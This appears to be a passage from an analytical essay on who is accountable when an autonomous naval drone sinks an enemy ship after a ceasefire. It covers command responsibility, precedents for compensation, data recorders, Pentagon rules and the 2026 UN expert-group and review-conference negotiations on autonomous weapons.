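A warship is normally a lawful target during an armed conflict, and a ceasefire does not necessarily end the conflict legally. The admiral therefore probably committed no war crime when the boat sank the patrol vessel, even if A owes B compensation. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but if the boat had instead sunk a ferry that its software mistook for a warship, prosecutors might find nobody who intended to attack civilians.

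Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is also responsible for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine assumes that the subordinates can commit crimes, which an autonomous boat cannot do. Prosecutors would have a better case against an admiral who learned that his boats were sinking ferries and kept them on patrol, although lawyers disagree about whether knowingly taking such a risk is enough to convict him.

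Panama argued in a UN expert group that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when a weapon's operation leads to a war crime, according to an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that also covers land mines.

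The admiral may still lose his job. Leys cited a study that found people hold civilian and military leaders no less responsible for harm when an autonomous weapon causes it. A could also court-martial an officer who received the government's stop order and failed to act on it. But a trial takes months, and B has to decide within hours whether to fire back.

### How rivals have made amends

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called the attack a mistake and apologised, and in 1989 it agreed to pay $27.3 million to the families of the dead. The United States let the matter rest, although its investigators never questioned the pilot. It was more worried about Iran, which Iraq was fighting at the time, so it had reason to be forgiving.

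In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed a targeting error and outdated maps, apologised, and later paid China $4.5 million for the victims and $28 million for the building. China rejected the explanation but accepted the money, and relations recovered. So A's amends could be useful even if B did not believe A's account.

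People carried out both attacks, and the two governments involved in each were not at war with each other. A and B have been sinking each other's ships for weeks, so an apology would have to overcome much more suspicion. Consultations like those Horowitz and Scharre proposed in their incidents agreement would at least give A a place to apologize.

### When a malfunction is a convenient explanation

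In Leys's scenario, a Russian battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several prominent Turkish politicians. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty, and American public opinion strongly supports Turkey. Leys wrote that "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," so Washington can point to Russia's claim of a software fault and, instead of fighting, call for international inspections of the system or for Russia to withdraw its batteries from the area.

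The United States can step back fairly easily, because it has lost nobody. Turkey might want to retaliate to preserve its credibility. In the strait, B has lost 12 sailors, but it values the truce, so it has some reason to accept the explanation.

One objection is that a government whose excuses are accepted will use them to cover deliberate attacks. Suppose A gains 1 point by sinking a patrol vessel, and retaliation would lose A 4 points. If B accepts claims of malfunction 90 per cent of the time, A gains 0.6 points on average from an attack. If B accepts them half the time, A loses 1 point on average. A no longer gains from attacking once B accepts 75 per cent of such claims or fewer. But B would then also retaliate for at least a quarter of genuine accidents, and any one of those reprisals could restart the war.

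Compensation could deter A with less danger. If A had to pay the equivalent of 1.5 points for every ship its boats sank during the truce, a deliberate attack would leave A half a point worse off even if B accepted every excuse. B would not have to work out whether A was lying, and A would have a reason to prevent real accidents. This would fail if A refused to pay, or if the target were worth far more than the payment, as B's only aircraft carrier might be just before an invasion.

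The excuse also becomes less believable each time A uses it. Suppose B is 90 per cent sure that A is honest. It thinks an honest A would have such an accident in 5 per cent of months, while a dishonest A would stage one in 50 per cent. One sinking lowers B's confidence to about 47 per cent, and another the next month lowers it to about 8 per cent.

Leys's idea is compatible with a principle that the expert group has adopted. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". If A truthfully tells B that nobody ordered the attack, B has a reason not to retaliate, but A must still pay for the ship.

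### What could recorded data settle?

A's explanation would be more persuasive if B could check it. According to Leys, in 2016 the Defense Science Board raised the possibility of fitting autonomous weapons with a "black box" that could show why they acted as they did. After the sinking in the strait, such records might answer some of B's questions.

| B's question | Record that could help | What B might still doubt |
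|---|---|---|
| Did A order its boats to stop? | The order and its time, as stored on boats that received it | Whether A left some boats out on purpose |
| Did this boat receive the order? | The boat's radio log | Whether someone had disabled its receiver |
| When would its permission to attack have lapsed? | Its settings and a history of changes | Why A chose that length |
| What did it detect? | Radar and camera data | Whether the data are genuine |
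| Why did it attack this vessel? | The software version and its calculations | Possibly everything, if the software learned its own rules |

Colijn and Podar argue that the opacity of AI systems makes it significantly harder to understand why a system made a particular decision. A log might show that a boat classified a ferry as a warship with 93 per cent confidence, but not which features of the ferry caused the error. After a truce, however, the dispute is mostly about whether A sent the stop order and whether the boat received it. Investigators can check both in a radio log, even if nobody understands the targeting software.

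The log has to survive, and the logs in Leys's South China Sea scenario do not. Many merchant ships carry a data recorder in a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks, and A could fit its boats with something similar. B might find the capsule first, so A would want to encrypt the data. To show later that nobody had altered it, A could use the sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

Leys also doubted that a report after the event would help much once a malfunction had led to fighting. Reading a damaged recorder could take days, so A and B could agree that neither would retaliate for a single sinking until, say, 48 hours after the other had handed over its data. B would be safer waiting if its boats could defend themselves.

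International rules might have made such records more common. The expert group's draft of July 2026 called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that paragraph. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that states removed the references to those qualities from the final version. Armed forces have a military reason to resist at least the call for predictability, because a perfectly predictable weapon would, Leys thought, be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy.

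The December draft also required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents. Because the mechanisms are internal, A would investigate itself and would not have to tell B what it found. The duty covered only incidents that may violate humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, so it might not apply to sinking a warship after a truce has begun.

### American rules on deactivation

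The Pentagon's requirement that its forces be able to stop a misbehaving weapon dates from February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, repeats the wording of the "governable" principle. That wording may not cover A's strays, because a boat whose permission to attack has two hours left is behaving as A intended.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. This resembles expiring authority, although the commander decides how long the period lasts. The directive also bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets by themselves if communications fail. That rule does not cover autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again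 before use.

These are the Pentagon's instructions to its own staff. A rival could not claim compensation on the grounds that an American commander had ignored them, and the United States can change them without asking anyone. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the version of 25 January 2023 that Sari (2026) cites may no longer be current.

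In 2023 the United States put similar wording into an international document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it should have safeguards against failures, such as "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, so endorsing states can use it as a standard for criticising each other but not as the basis for a legal claim. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia, the United States' two main rivals, had not, so the United States could not hold them even to that standard.

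### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The expert group's December draft had a more specific rule on stopping. It said states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" and/or contain mechanisms that make them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A boat with a working timer but no receiver could therefore comply. The draft did not define "timely", so A could call a two-week timer timely and B could disagree. The rules on scattered land mines, by contrast, set failure rates and deadlines in days.

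The ability to deactivate a weapon was still in the draft when the final session opened. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, listed it among the points that states should keep. Three days later, after many changes, the group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's later list of deletions does not mention deactivation, which suggests, but does not prove, that the measure stayed in the text.

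During the session, delegations disagreed about how strict the control measures should be. According to the transcript of the United Nations meeting, the ICRC said states could not treat them as optional. It pointed out that some required only that a user be able to do something, not always do it. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and wanted states to adapt them to the circumstances. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" might turn essential safeguards into options.

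Another proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". This would come close to forbidding weapons that nobody can recall. Singapore objected that air defences face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. That is a good argument against requiring an override for every shot, but a weaker one against requiring a way to stop the weapon between attacks. The crew of a missile-defence gun may be unable to cancel a shot but can still switch the gun off an hour later.

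The agreed elements do not themselves place A under any legal duty to B. The group wrote them "without prejudging" whether they would become law. Before their adoption, Turkey stated its understanding that they created no new legal obligations and did not require states to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. Some paragraphs restate existing humanitarian law, which states must obey anyway, but none of that law sets a deadline for switching off a fleet when a truce begins.

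In the last days, states also narrowed the scope of the text from international law in general to humanitarian law. Bangladesh had argued for the wider wording because the law on the use of force and on state responsibility might also apply to autonomous weapons. B would rely on those rules after the sinking. They still bind A, but the text doesn't help B apply them to a stray boat.

### The review conference of November 2026

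The next decision fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Supporters of a treaty wanted it to start formal negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Khaama Press reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations.

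Support for binding rules had grown quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee, according to A News. At the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty. But the convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

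The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The United States had suggested a non-binding code of conduct in 2021. Human Rights Watch said the United States and Russia were among the states that weakened the expert group's text in September.

At a preparatory meeting that month, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applied fully to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it took. Under that approach, B would have to rely on whatever lost-link rule A chose. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate merely to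 deliberate would not resolve the remaining issues.

As a compromise, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument about applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

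The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. In its August paper, it asked for more than the expert group had accepted: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The rule would exclude a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a legitimate target only while they use it, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after they have gone.

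A's boats would probably satisfy both of the ICRC's demands, because they hunt warships. The proposed treaty is mainly meant to protect civilians and people who can no longer fight, so two navies could obey it while their boats went on sinking each other during a truce. A binding duty to make weapons stop in time would matter more to B, because breaking it would make A responsible to B under international law even if the truce was vague.

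Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that chose to join it. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly as another place to start negotiations if the convention remains blocked. Supporters could finish a treaty there even if the United States and Russia objected, but neither would have to join, so it might not cover the rivals most likely to need it.

### The United States and China

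Washington and Beijing have made a few commitments directly to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections or penalties. The Soviet system as Podvig describes it would have complied, because a person made the final decision. The statement also did not cover conventional weapons, so a fleet of conventionally armed boats that nobody could recall would not violate it.

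The two governments went a little further in September 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

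An incident channel could support mutual accountability because it is meant to let one government tell the other what has gone wrong. But an AI incident could be a cyberattack by a runaway program or a weapon that ignores a truce, and it is unclear whether the channel covers both. It is also unclear whether the next exchange, due by November, took place, or whether either government has used the channel. In a case like the sinking in the strait, the officials at each end would need to reach the navy within minutes and have permission to disclose which boats were missing.
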